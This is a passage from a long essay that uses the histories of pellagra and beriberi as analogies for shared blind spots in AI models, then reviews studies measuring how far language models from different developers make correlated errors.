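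Frank describes local pride and the cotton industry's interests as further obstacles, because blaming the diet implicated employers. But some of the same critics also objected, with good scientific reason, that Southerners had long eaten this diet without an epidemic. Goldberger's explanation was incomplete until someone noticed that the cornmeal had changed.

Another difficulty was that so many people shared the suspect diet. *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) reports that a colleague of Goldberger's read out the foods that had made the prisoners ill at a medical meeting in late 1915, and said that nearly every poor person in the South lived on them. If almost everyone in a district eats the same food, comparing sick and healthy neighbours reveals little about whether that food causes the disease. In 1916, to challenge the infection theory directly, Goldberger and his assistant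 injected each other with a patient's blood, and they and other volunteers swallowed capsules of scabs from patients' rashes. None of them developed pellagra. Even so, Frank dates full acceptance of the dietary cause to the Second World War.

### Cotton and the boll weevil

Writers often call pellagra a disease of monoculture. Clay and colleagues mean cotton by this, though many readers will think of maize. Cotton crowded out food grown for local markets in the South, and poor families bought Midwestern cornmeal instead. South Carolina's population tripled between 1850 and 1935 while its food production stayed about the same.

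This is hard to test by comparing places with more and less cotton, since cotton districts may have had more pellagra just because they were poorer. Clay and colleagues therefore used the boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton plants and spread across the South whether or not farmers were ready for it. It entered South Carolina in 1917 and by 1922 had reached every Carolina county it would invade. If cotton caused pellagra by displacing food, the disease should have declined most where the beetle destroyed the most cotton.

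The study compared 141 counties in North and South Carolina from 1915 to 1925. Of these, 32 had grown a great deal of cotton per person in 1909, 87 had grown less, and the boll weevil never reached the remaining 22. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in pellagra deaths in low-cotton counties after the weevil's arrival from the change in high-cotton counties. This removes the effect of lasting differences between counties and of any trend they all shared.

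Pellagra deaths fell after the weevil arrived, and the coefficients in Clay and colleagues' paper imply that they fell about 19 percent more in high-cotton counties than in low-cotton ones, or about 23 percent more after adjusting for malaria and urbanisation. The coefficients are −0.205 and −0.267 on a logarithmic scale. The paper itself reports 23 and 31 percent, which are somewhat too high, apparently because the minus sign was dropped in the conversion.

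Population loss is a larger concern, because the weevil drove people out of cotton counties and fewer residents means fewer deaths from any cause. The extra fall in deaths per head was about 14 percent with the adjustments and about 10 percent without them, though the unadjusted figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no sign that women of childbearing age and young children, the groups most prone to pellagra, had left at higher rates than others. In North Carolina, death rates from typhoid, tuberculosis, measles and pneumonia did not fall significantly when the weevil came, so a general improvement in health is an unlikely explanation.

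The change in crops also fits the theory. After the weevil arrived, corn acreage per person rose 7.5 percent in high-cotton counties relative to low-cotton ones, and farmers planted more peanuts and sweet potatoes. Local corn was more nutritious than shipped meal because local millers left the germ in. But acreage figures don't show what the poorest families ate, and the prisoners in Goldberger's experiment fell ill even though their menu included sweet potatoes.

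The weevil made farmers poorer, which would normally worsen their diets, yet pellagra declined. Poverty mattered, and pellagra was most common in the poorest households, but the decline suggests that the supply of other food mattered separately. In Clay and colleagues' account, growing a cash crop causes malnutrition only if the food people buy is worse than the food it replaces and they don't spend their extra earnings on something better.

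A survey of 1935–36 still showed the shortage of other food. Rural southern households used about 1.4 pounds of cornmeal and grits per person a week, compared with almost none outside the South. They also used 12 ounces of bottled milk per person, compared with 56 elsewhere, although these figures exclude milk from a family's own cow.

### One supply chain, two effects

In 1937 the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem identified the missing nutrient as niacin. He used liver extracts to cure black tongue, a disease of dogs that resembles pellagra. His team purified the extract until they had crystals of niacin. A year later doctors showed that niacin also cured pellagra in people.

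Some bakers began adding high-vitamin yeast to their bread in 1938, but poor Southerners bought little bread, and many baked their own. Between 1942 and 1949, 28 states passed laws requiring millers or bakers to enrich their products. Only six of these states, all in the South, included cornmeal and grits. South Carolina, for instance, covered bread and flour in 1942 and added corn products a year later.

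Those six laws had effects beyond the states that passed them. Clay and colleagues write that they spurred the big Midwestern producers to fortify their cornmeal and grits. A 1957 survey found niacin in nearly all the hominy grits on sale and in most cornmeal, though Florida and Virginia lagged. The same mills and railways that had spread the deficiency across the South now distributed the niacin. A few large producers could add it to millions of meals without persuading each family to keep a cow or change its cooking, which many poor families couldn't have afforded anyway.

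It is uncertain how much the laws contributed to pellagra's decline. The disease was already falling sharply after 1937, before any state required fortification, and by then doctors knew how to treat it. Clay and colleagues associate the laws with a further drop of about 11 percent in the death rate in the counties with the most cotton or the most pellagra. Park, Sempos and colleagues (2000), in *Effectiveness of food fortification in the United States*, also conclude that fortification played a significant role, but stress that its effect is hard to isolate without a controlled trial. By the 1950s the disease had nearly vanished from the United States.

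Treating patients one at a time does not keep pellagra from returning. In the late 1970s Frank worked at a hospital in Tanzania, where maize had displaced more nutritious grains such as finger millet. He cured pellagra within days with injections that cost a few pennies, but many of the same patients came back the next year at the end of the dry season, when stored maize was all they had left to eat.

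### Processing and displacement in AI

Pellagra suggests that the harm from relying on a shared AI model will depend less on the model than on how companies adapt it and which other sources people still use. Mexican villagers lived on maize without getting pellagra, while Carolina mill workers who relied on it became ill. If the comparison holds, two populations that use the same base model equally often could fare quite differently.

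Fine-tuning is the closest AI counterpart to milling. A base model may have learned regional usages or minority opinions that its fine-tuned versions rarely produce. If the material is still in the model but hard to draw out, like the niacin in untreated maize, different instructions or fine-tuning should recover it. If fine-tuning has removed it, or the training text never contained it, someone has to add it, as the millers did with niacin. Researchers can start to tell these cases apart by giving the same tasks to a base model and its fine-tuned versions.

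Clay and colleagues' two conditions for harm from cotton also apply to AI use. A student who asks a chatbot instead of reading three books loses something only if the answer lacks what the books would have supplied and the student doesn't use the time saved to find it elsewhere. The prediction would fail if people who rely on AI for nearly everything did no worse than people who use it alongside other sources, or if every product built on a model had the same gaps regardless of how its developer had fine-tuned the model. Experiments are needed to test whether AI output is narrow in the first place.

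Finding such a gap may be harder than filling it. Tests of AI models measure only what their designers thought to measure, and the maize diet passed the protein test even though it lacked a vitamin. Goldberger got his first clue from nurses who ate differently from their patients. If nearly everyone comes to use the same few models, researchers will have to find people who don't, or ask some users to stop for a while, to see what the others are missing.

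## Beriberi: a remedy found before its explanation

Doctors who studied beriberi made such comparisons repeatedly, on ships, in prisons and once, by accident, in a chicken house. The disease mostly affects people who live on white rice. It usually starts with numbness and weakness in the legs, and may end in paralysis or heart failure. *Antineuritic Vitamin and Beriberi*, the 1929 Nobel lecture of the Dutch doctor Christiaan Eijkman, describes soldiers who shot well at target practice in the morning and had fallen victim to the disease by evening. The Japanese navy got rid of beriberi in the 1880s by acting on a theory that turned out to be wrong. The army's doctors rejected both the theory and the remedy, and the army later lost more than 27,000 men to beriberi in a single war.

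### What polishing removes

The missing nutrient is thiamine (vitamin B1). Cells need it to get energy from glucose, the main fuel of the brain, heart, muscles and nerves. The body stores little thiamine, and *Wernicke's encephalopathy* (Ott and Werneke, 2020) reports that symptoms can appear within eight weeks of a serious drop in intake.

Most of the thiamine in rice is in the germ and outer layers of the grain, which millers remove by polishing. Smith and Hess (2021), in *Infantile thiamine deficiency in South and Southeast Asia*, report 0.54 milligrams of thiamine per 100 grams of brown rice and 0.07 per 100 grams of white. Eating more white rice does not make up the difference, because the body needs more thiamine when it burns more carbohydrate. Ott and Werneke recommend at least 0.4 milligrams per 1,000 kilocalories and say that deficiency threatens at 0.2. Uncooked white rice has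 about 350 kilocalories per 100 grams, so it supplies about 0.2 milligrams per 1,000 kilocalories, and washing and boiling remove some of that. Brown rice supplies about 1.5.

Nakayama (2021) explains that people preferred white rice because they found it tastier and more prestigious, and because it resisted rot and insects, which made it easier to store and transport. Degermed cornmeal had the same commercial advantage. According to Allchin's classroom account of Eijkman's work, steam-driven mills began to replace hand-pounding in Asia in the early 1870s, and beriberi became more common as they spread. Parboiling rice before milling preserves some of its thiamine by moving the vitamin into the part of the grain that survives polishing. But it also darkens the rice, and in parts of Southeast Asia very white rice is still a sign of prosperity.

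### Who fell ill in Japan

Pellagra was worst among the poorest Southerners, but few of Japan's poorest peasants got beriberi. *Short History of Epidemiology for Noninfectious Diseases in Japan* (Aoki, 2006) describes how white rice spread from courtiers and wealthy samurai to lower-ranking samurai and townspeople after 1603. By the late seventeenth century, beriberi was common in Kyoto, Osaka and Edo (now Tokyo). It remained rare in the countryside, where few people could afford to eat rice as their staple.

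People called beriberi the "affliction of Edo". Bay (2008), in *Beriberi, Military Medicine, and Medical Authority in Prewar Japan*, quotes a doctor of the period who noticed that samurai and merchants fell ill in the city and recovered on the way home after crossing the Hakone pass. The doctor suspected Edo's water or soil. The travellers had presumably also left the city's white rice behind, but nobody had a reason to suspect it because it was considered the best food in the country.

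In the late nineteenth century, higher incomes, imports and a tax reform brought white rice to many more people. The army and navy served it, which made military service attractive to young men who had rarely eaten it at home. A soldier's daily ration was about a litre of uncooked rice. Aoki reports that 10 to 20 percent of drafted soldiers had beriberi, as did about half of naval personnel on long voyages.

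### Takaki's ships

The naval doctor Kanehiro Takaki returned to Japan in 1880 after five years at a London medical school. The navy had kept records of beriberi since 1878, and for six years the annual rate ranged from 22 to 40 percent. In 1882, doctors recorded 1,929 cases in a force of 4,769, though some men fell ill more than once in a year.

Takaki compared crews, barracks and ranks. He found that rank explained who fell ill, while the season and the men's clothing and living quarters did not. Rates were high among sailors, students and prisoners but low among officers. According to old logs, beriberi increased late in a voyage, as food ran short, and improved in harbour. Since officers ate more expensive food with more protein, Takaki suspected the diet. He calculated the ratio of nitrogen, which indicates protein, to carbon, which comes largely from carbohydrate. A British standard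 for military rations was about 1 to 15, while the sailors' food often had a ratio of 1 to 25 or worse. He concluded that they were eating too much carbohydrate and too little protein.

Officers and sailors differed in many ways besides food, so comparing them by rank could not show whether food caused beriberi. Takaki found a better comparison in the voyage of the training ship Ryujo, which sailed in December 1882 for New Zealand, South America and Hawaii. By its return in October 1883, 169 of the 376 men aboard had developed beriberi and 25 had died, all of them sailors or petty officers. The James Lind Library's *Kanehiro Takaki and the control of beriberi in the Japanese Navy* adds that the ship had to stop in Hawaii because so many men were unfit for duty, and that the sick recovered after it took on meat and vegetables there.

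Takaki persuaded the government to send another training ship, the Tsukuba, along the same route with more meat and bread and less rice. The voyage cost so much that the navy had to draw on the next year's budget. The Tsukuba left in February 1884 and came back in November. None of its 333 men had died. Only 14 had fallen ill, and they had not been eating the new diet.

These were different crews in different years, and the men who avoided the new food may have differed from their shipmates in other ways. But the drop in cases across the whole navy was too large to be explained by an ordinary good year. According to the figures Bay reproduces, cases fell from 1,236 in 1883 to 718 in 1884, 41 in 1885 and 3 in 1886, while the force grew by more than half.

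Many sailors hated the bread and threw it into the sea. Takaki therefore switched to rice mixed with barley, which traditional Japanese doctors had long prescribed for beriberi. An army unit in Osaka had also tried it, after noticing that few prisoners who ate it had the disease. The navy remained almost free of beriberi.

Aoki quotes the historian Seizo Yamashita, who suspected that Takaki had embellished the story. Takaki wrote most of his descriptions of the work after he retired, and Yamashita could not find the raw records of Takaki's surveys. This is a reason to doubt that the research was as orderly as it now sounds, but a weaker reason to doubt the remedy, because beriberi also declined in army units that adopted barley.

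### A mistaken theory and the army's losses

Takaki's diet worked because protein-rich foods also tend to contain thiamine. The match is imperfect, since white rice with plenty of egg white would have satisfied his ratio while supplying hardly any thiamine. Later animal experiments disproved his theory, and Aoki considers it lucky that the foods Takaki chose contained enough of the vitamin.

Takaki's opponents therefore had a sound objection to his theory. The army surgeon Rintaro Mori, who had trained in Germany, cited new European research that people needed less protein than experts had believed. He also complained that the Tsukuba experiment had no control group, a similar group eating the old diet at the same time. Mori was right that a comparison with the Ryujo, from the previous year, could not rule out a change in some other cause.

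Most of the leading doctors at Tokyo Imperial University thought beriberi was an infection. Four weeks after Takaki published his data, one of them announced that he had found the bacterium, though he couldn't reproduce the result. Bay argues that these doctors accepted only laboratory evidence about causes, not statistics, and that the use of barley reminded them of the traditional medicine they wanted to leave behind. Tadanori Ishiguro, who became head of the army's medical service, blamed stale air in the barracks.

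In a laboratory test, Mori fed six soldiers white rice, rice with barley and a Western diet for eight days each, and measured the calories they consumed and whether their bodies gained or lost nitrogen. White rice came out best on both measures. But neither measure reflected thiamine intake, and eight days was too short for a deficiency to show. The test compared the diets only as sources of energy and protein, yet in 1890 Ishiguro used it to assure the army minister that rice alone was the best ration.

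Soldiers did not always eat the official ration. According to *Efficacy vs. Ideology*, medical officers in many units added barley from the mid-1880s and their superiors tolerated it, but in wartime the army went back to white rice. During the war with China in 1894–95, the army recorded 30,126 cases of beriberi and 1,860 deaths, while the navy had no cases. In newly occupied Taiwan, there were 21,087 cases and 2,104 deaths in 1895 alone. The army's chief doctor there, Yorinori Toki, began serving barley, but Ishiguro ordered him to stop on the grounds that the practice had no scientific basis.

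In 1900 the army officially recognised that barley helped, yet it fed its troops white rice when it went to war with Russia in 1904. About 250,000 soldiers developed beriberi. Aoki puts the deaths at over 27,800, or 3 percent of all troops. The epidemic subsided after the war minister, Masatake Terauchi, bypassed the medical bureau and sent barley to the front. He had suffered from beriberi himself and ate barley for it.

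The army's doctors rightly doubted the protein explanation, but they mistakenly treated its weakness as evidence against the remedy. Barley was cheaper than rice, so the army could have fed it to half its units and used the rest as the control group that Mori said was missing. By 1904 the navy had also been almost free of beriberi for nearly twenty years. Even so, Japanese medicine did not fully accept the vitamin explanation until 1924–25.

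### Eijkman's chickens

Doctors in the Dutch East Indies had linked beriberi to food before Takaki did. *A fresh look at thiamine deficiency* (Bourassa, Bergeron and Brown, 2021) reports that naval surgeons there found the disease in 60 percent of Javanese sailors, compared with 1 percent of Europeans who served on the same ships but ate different food. In 1873–74 one of these surgeons, F. J. van Leent, cut the rate among non-European crews from 60 to 7 percent by adding vegetables, meat, bacon and butter to their diet. Like Takaki, he thought the rice diet contained too little protein, and he also thought it contained too little fat.

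A Dutch government commission that arrived in Java in 1886 rejected this theory, again with some reason. Strong, well-fed people often caught beriberi, which simple malnutrition could not explain. The commission looked for a bacterium and left its young assistant, Eijkman, to continue the search.

He tried to infect chickens with material from sick birds. The injected birds became unsteady, fell over and died, but so did the uninjected birds he had kept apart as controls. At first this looked like an infection that had spread through the whole laboratory, but then the disease disappeared.

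Eijkman later learned that his assistant had been saving money by feeding the chickens leftover white rice from the military hospital, until a new cook refused to supply military rice for non-military use. The birds ate this rice from 17 June to 27 November. The disease broke out on 10 July and cleared up in the last days of November. The control group had been useless because all the birds ate the same food and only the injections differed.

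Eijkman then varied the food on purpose. Chickens on polished rice usually fell ill after three or four weeks, and those on unpolished rice stayed healthy. Adding the bran back, or often just changing the diet, cured sick birds. Eijkman wrongly thought that a poison formed when the chickens ate starch, and that something in the bran neutralised it. His successor, Gerrit Grijns, realised that the body needed the substance in the bran as a nutrient. Grijns found that mung beans also protected the chickens and that starchy foods other than rice could make them ill, which was evidence against a poison specific to rice.

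### Vorderman's prisons

Javanese prisons served polished or unpolished rice depending on local custom, which created conditions close to an experiment on people. In 1896 Adolphe Vorderman, the island's civilian medical inspector, surveyed about 100 prisons with nearly 280,000 inmates. Beriberi affected 1 in 10,000 inmates at prisons that served unpolished rice, 1 in 416 at those that served a mixture, and 1 in 39 at those that served polished rice. *Christiaan Eijkman (1856–1930)* (Pietrzak, 2018) gives the underlying counts as 9 cases among 95,000 prisoners on unpolished rice and 4,200 among 150,000 on polished rice. On those figures, the risk was about 300 times as high on polished rice, as Eijkman also reported.

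The James Lind Library highlights the steps Vorderman took to avoid bias. He kept his interest in the rice secret so that suppliers would not switch to a better kind before he arrived. He sent samples to the capital, where experts classified them from bottles marked only with letters or numbers. He showed his colleagues how many inmates in each prison had beriberi only after they had assigned every prison to a type of rice.

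Vorderman also checked the rival explanations. If stale air caused beriberi, as Ishiguro believed, badly ventilated prisons should have had more of it. Beriberi occurred in 7 of 21 badly ventilated prisons and in 28 of 68 well-ventilated ones. Overcrowded prisons had no more beriberi than sparsely populated ones.

Critics still objected that an infection might be attacking prisoners weakened by a poor diet. In 1902 one doctor reported that mental patients who received mung beans had no beriberi, while 42 percent of patients in other pavilions, where staff had disinfected the rice, fell ill. He concluded that the beans had helped patients resist an infection. In 1905 William Fletcher assigned inmates at an asylum in Kuala Lumpur alternately to polished and unpolished rice, so that their diet no longer depended on local custom. The unpolished rice protected them from beriberi, which removed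 more of the doubt.

### When everyone eats the same food

All of these advances came from comparing groups that ate differently. Theory helped less, since Takaki and Eijkman both found effective remedies while holding mistaken theories. Doctors at the time associated disease with the presence of something harmful, which was one obstacle. *Germ theory, beriberi, and the deficiency theory of disease* quotes a 1919 British report on how hard doctors found it to believe in "causation prefixed by a minus sign".

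The other obstacle, as with pellagra, was that the people at risk often all ate the same food. Rose (1985) points out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause, comparing the sick with the healthy identifies only what makes some people more susceptible than others.

This problem arose in a study of beriberi in Cambodian infants. Smith and Hess report that infants with signs of the disease had 48 nanomoles of active thiamine per litre of blood and infants without them had 56, which was not a real difference. American infants had 132, so both Cambodian groups were low, but comparing only those two groups would make thiamine seem hardly to matter. Some experts suspect that an infection or other stress brings on acute beriberi in infants who are already deficient. If so, a study confined to Cambodia might correctly identify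 the infection but miss the shared deficiency that made both groups susceptible.

Thiamine deficiency may also harm people who look healthy. Bourassa and colleagues describe a group of Israeli infants who drank a formula made without thiamine by mistake. Some had no symptoms at the time but had lasting cognitive problems later in childhood.

### Comparison groups for AI

Beriberi, like pellagra, suggests that a deficiency shared by all the leading AI models will be hard to see without people or systems that do not depend on them. If every major model gives poor advice about a farming method because hardly anyone has written about it, farmers who use one company's chatbot will do no worse than farmers who use another's. Comparing the two groups would repeat the flaw in Eijkman's first experiment, in which the control birds lived in separate cages but ate the same rice. A useful comparison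 would need farmers who learned from their neighbours, or a model trained on knowledge that the others never received. Such a model may be difficult to find because similarity between models is hard to measure.

Standard tests may miss such a gap, as Mori's test missed the lack of thiamine. But developers can run the equivalent of Eijkman's feeding experiments by training small models with and without a certain body of text. This gives them an advantage over nineteenth-century medicine, but only for the parts of the training data that somebody has thought to vary.

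The prediction would be wrong if testers regularly found such shared gaps using only the models and their answers. It would also be much weaker if users noticed the gaps and complained, though the case of the Israeli infants is a reason not to count on that.

Takaki's success suggests that people can act on a deficiency before they understand it. A hospital could have some of its doctors make diagnoses without AI and compare their results with those of colleagues who use it, even if nobody could explain a difference. Such comparisons would be easier to start while many doctors still work both with and without AI. Japanese peasants who could not afford white rice were a natural comparison group for city dwellers, but that group shrank as the country grew richer and more peasants began to eat white rice.

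## Whether AI models from different companies make the same mistakes

A farmer who doubts one company's chatbot can ask another's the same question, but the second answer does little to check the first if both models make the same mistakes. Most agreement between good models comes from both being right, so researchers study the cases that models get wrong. They measure error correlation, which is the extent to which two models err on the same cases and in the same way.

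### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, 71 models matched 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models matched 42 percent of the time. Most of its questions had ten options, and the chance rate was 13 percent.

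Random choice is a low baseline, though, because writers of multiple-choice tests include wrong answers that look right. Suppose 70 percent of the mistakes on a question go to one tempting option, 20 percent to another and 10 percent to the third. If two unconnected models both get the question wrong, they will pick the same wrong answer 54 percent of the time.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than an average pair. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often in a third dataset, of ratings of job applicants, which they also used to simulate hiring.

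On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. They look like two seed brands selling the same corn, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure starts from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so one should expect them to coincide on 82 percent. The measure then asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the models fill:

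$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A score of zero means two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a score of one means they agree completely. The full version of the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its first choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and on one of their two tests it rose in all 14 subjects.

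Fine-tuning may be part of the reason, since the trend was steeper among fine-tuned models than among base models. The base versions of Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, which are from different families, scored 0.04 for similarity, but their fine-tuned versions scored 0.17. Developers may have fine-tuned both models on similar examples.

Similarity between models also distorts the grades they give one another. One of the larger Qwen models marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

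### How much a second opinion adds

The correlation between sources' errors can be converted into an equivalent number of independent opinions. Suppose *n* equally good sources estimate the same quantity. Each source's errors have variance σ², the average squared distance from their mean. Any two sources' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall perfectly together.

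A user who averages the *n* estimates also averages their errors. The variance of that average contains *n* terms of σ², one for each source, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair of different sources, all divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

If the sources were independent, *m* of them would give a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent sources:

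$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For three models with an error correlation of 0.77, this is 3 divided by 2.54, or about 1.2. Ten such models are worth 1.26. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* shows why more models hardly help:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/n}$$

As *n* grows, the term (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks but stays above zero as long as *r* is below 1, so the effective number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.77, a thousand models are equivalent to less than 1.3 independent ones.

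The formula measures only how much averaging reduces the random variation in an estimate. If every source is 10 percent too high on average, the combined estimate will be too, regardless of the correlation between sources.

### Forecasts of real events

The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a set of three studies that use questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus members estimate the probability that something will happen by a given date, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast.

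For the first study, Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions with known outcomes. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. Spiro estimates that the three are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, but that is the upper limit for any number of models with this average correlation. The figure for three models is 1.2.

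This definition of error makes forecasters look more alike than they are. Suppose two people each say, correctly, that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Both have an error of +0.5 if it lands tails and −0.5 if it lands heads. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has made a mistake, because both errors include the same random outcome. If each person also makes independent mistakes, typically of 15 percentage points, the correlation is still about 0.92, because the coin contributes a variance of 0.25 and the mistakes only 0.0225.

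Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for the unpredictability of events. The average squared error of the forecasts, known as the Brier score, was between 0.16 and 0.18 for the models and 0.084 for the community. The community's score reflects its own mistakes as well as unpredictability, so unpredictability accounts for at most 0.084. Subtracting that amount from both the models' error variances and the part they share leaves a correlation of at least about 0.5, which makes three models equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation between the models' errors is therefore substantial, but lower than the uncorrected 0.77. Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures are based on the same definition of error and on equally unpredictable events.

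The second study looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Community forecasts on these questions shifted slightly towards the models' later forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But the community forecasts were also becoming more accurate as news came in, and once Spiro allowed for this, no clear influence from the models remained.

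This is weak evidence that the models did not influence the forecasters. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its margin of error includes the possibility that forecasts moved toward the models' answers as strongly as toward the truth. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

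In the third study, Spiro averaged the errors within each of five topics. Before ChatGPT's launch, the average human errors across topics already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. On technology questions, for example, both people and models overestimated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics and 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance.

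Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from human writing. If so, a model may repeat a forecaster's own mistake while sounding impartial. However, the technology figure for the earlier period is based on 16 questions. A few surprising outcomes among them would have moved the human and model averages in the same direction, because both are calculated by subtracting the same outcomes from the forecasts.

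### Allowing for hard questions

A similar problem arises on ordinary tests because some questions are hard for everyone, and unrelated models tend to fail on them together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan, develops this into the main objection to the earlier findings. Garg was also one of Kim's co-authors.

Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models have no flaw in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each answer all the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones correctly, independently of each other. Each scores 80 percent overall. An analyst who knows only those scores and assumes the errors are independent would expect both models to be wrong on 4 percent of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). Both are actually wrong on 8 percent (0.5 ×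 0.4 × 0.4), which gives their errors a correlation of 0.25.

What counts as excess agreement therefore depends on the null model, which describes how the answers would look if nothing connected the AI models except the factors the analyst allows for. Kim's and Goel's teams essentially allowed for accuracy. Jo, Garg and Raghavan also allowed for difficulty, using a method from psychological testing called item response theory. It gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, which together determine the chance of a right answer. Beyond that, it treats answers as independent of one another. The researchers treated each answer option as its own item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a difficult item. Only agreement beyond what ability and difficulty predict is possible evidence of monoculture.

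On the HELM data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the null model predicted.

A second experiment showed that the method can miss similarities between models, which undermines the conclusion that they were never very alike. Nobody knows the true difficulty of a question, so the method estimates it from how many models get the question wrong. If every model has the same gap in its knowledge, the questions in that gap look hard, and the method counts the shared failure as a result of their difficulty. When the three researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation among them emerged as the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis. The researchers got the same result with 40 random forests, which are simpler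 prediction programs, trained on a single set of income data. Doctors had similar trouble linking beriberi to polished rice when all their patients ate it.

The HELM result could therefore mean that the models are fairly independent, or that they are all so alike that the method can't detect it, and the data do not show which. Some excess agreement remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has models from a wider range of developers. Those models grouped by developer and model family, and differences in skill between subjects did not explain the groups. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* concludes that this dataset does contain some monoculture. It also proves that a flexible enough null model can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide in advance what the null model should be allowed to explain.

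Goel and colleagues had also checked the effect of question difficulty and thought it unimportant, because models were about equally similar on easy and hard questions. But they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the same models got it wrong, so their check has the same limitation.

This objection matters little to someone who wants a second opinion, because two wrong answers are equally useless whether the question was hard or both models learned from the same bad web page. But anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know the cause. Drought and blight both cut the 1970 corn harvest, for example, but planting seed with a different cytoplasm could have prevented only the blight losses.

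### Measurements on the models of 2026

Most of the models in these studies have since been replaced. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, as judges that choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers, the judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models were right 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. This fits the earlier finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

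Hossain and colleagues also controlled for difficulty, which they measured by how the small models had done on the same pairs. The average correlation between frontier judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. Using other models to measure difficulty avoids the circularity that Jo, Garg and Raghavan describe. But the errors of small and frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07, so difficulty for small models barely predicts difficulty for frontier models, and controlling for it could hardly have changed the result.

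A faulty answer key could also create a false correlation, because judges that choose correctly will all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. If the key is wrong for 4 percent of the pairs and each judge independently errs on 4 percent, each judge will score about 92 percent, as the real ones did, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Nobody has shown that the key is this bad, but choosing the better of two answers is partly a matter of taste. As models become more accurate, errors in the key may account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

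*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used people instead of models to measure the difficulty of each of 1,000 items, based on how much the answers of 100 people varied. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a formula based on that correlation, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and any number of equally correlated models would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

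Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same strengths and weaknesses as the models, and the same trouble with items that people found hard, but whose errors were otherwise independent. Their majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for the real panel and 71.8 percent for its best single member. Difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between the simulated and real panels, and at most about a third in finer-grained analyses of this and two similar datasets. This is better evidence than Hossain's against the idea that models make the same mistakes because some items are hard, although the items that models find hard may differ from those that people do.

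The models may not really have been mistaken. When all nine were marked wrong, they had usually seen a contradiction where most people saw none, so they may have applied a stricter definition. Kohli gives an effective number of 5.8 for human annotators on the same items. That comparison favors the annotators, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them gave, so they could not all be wrong together.

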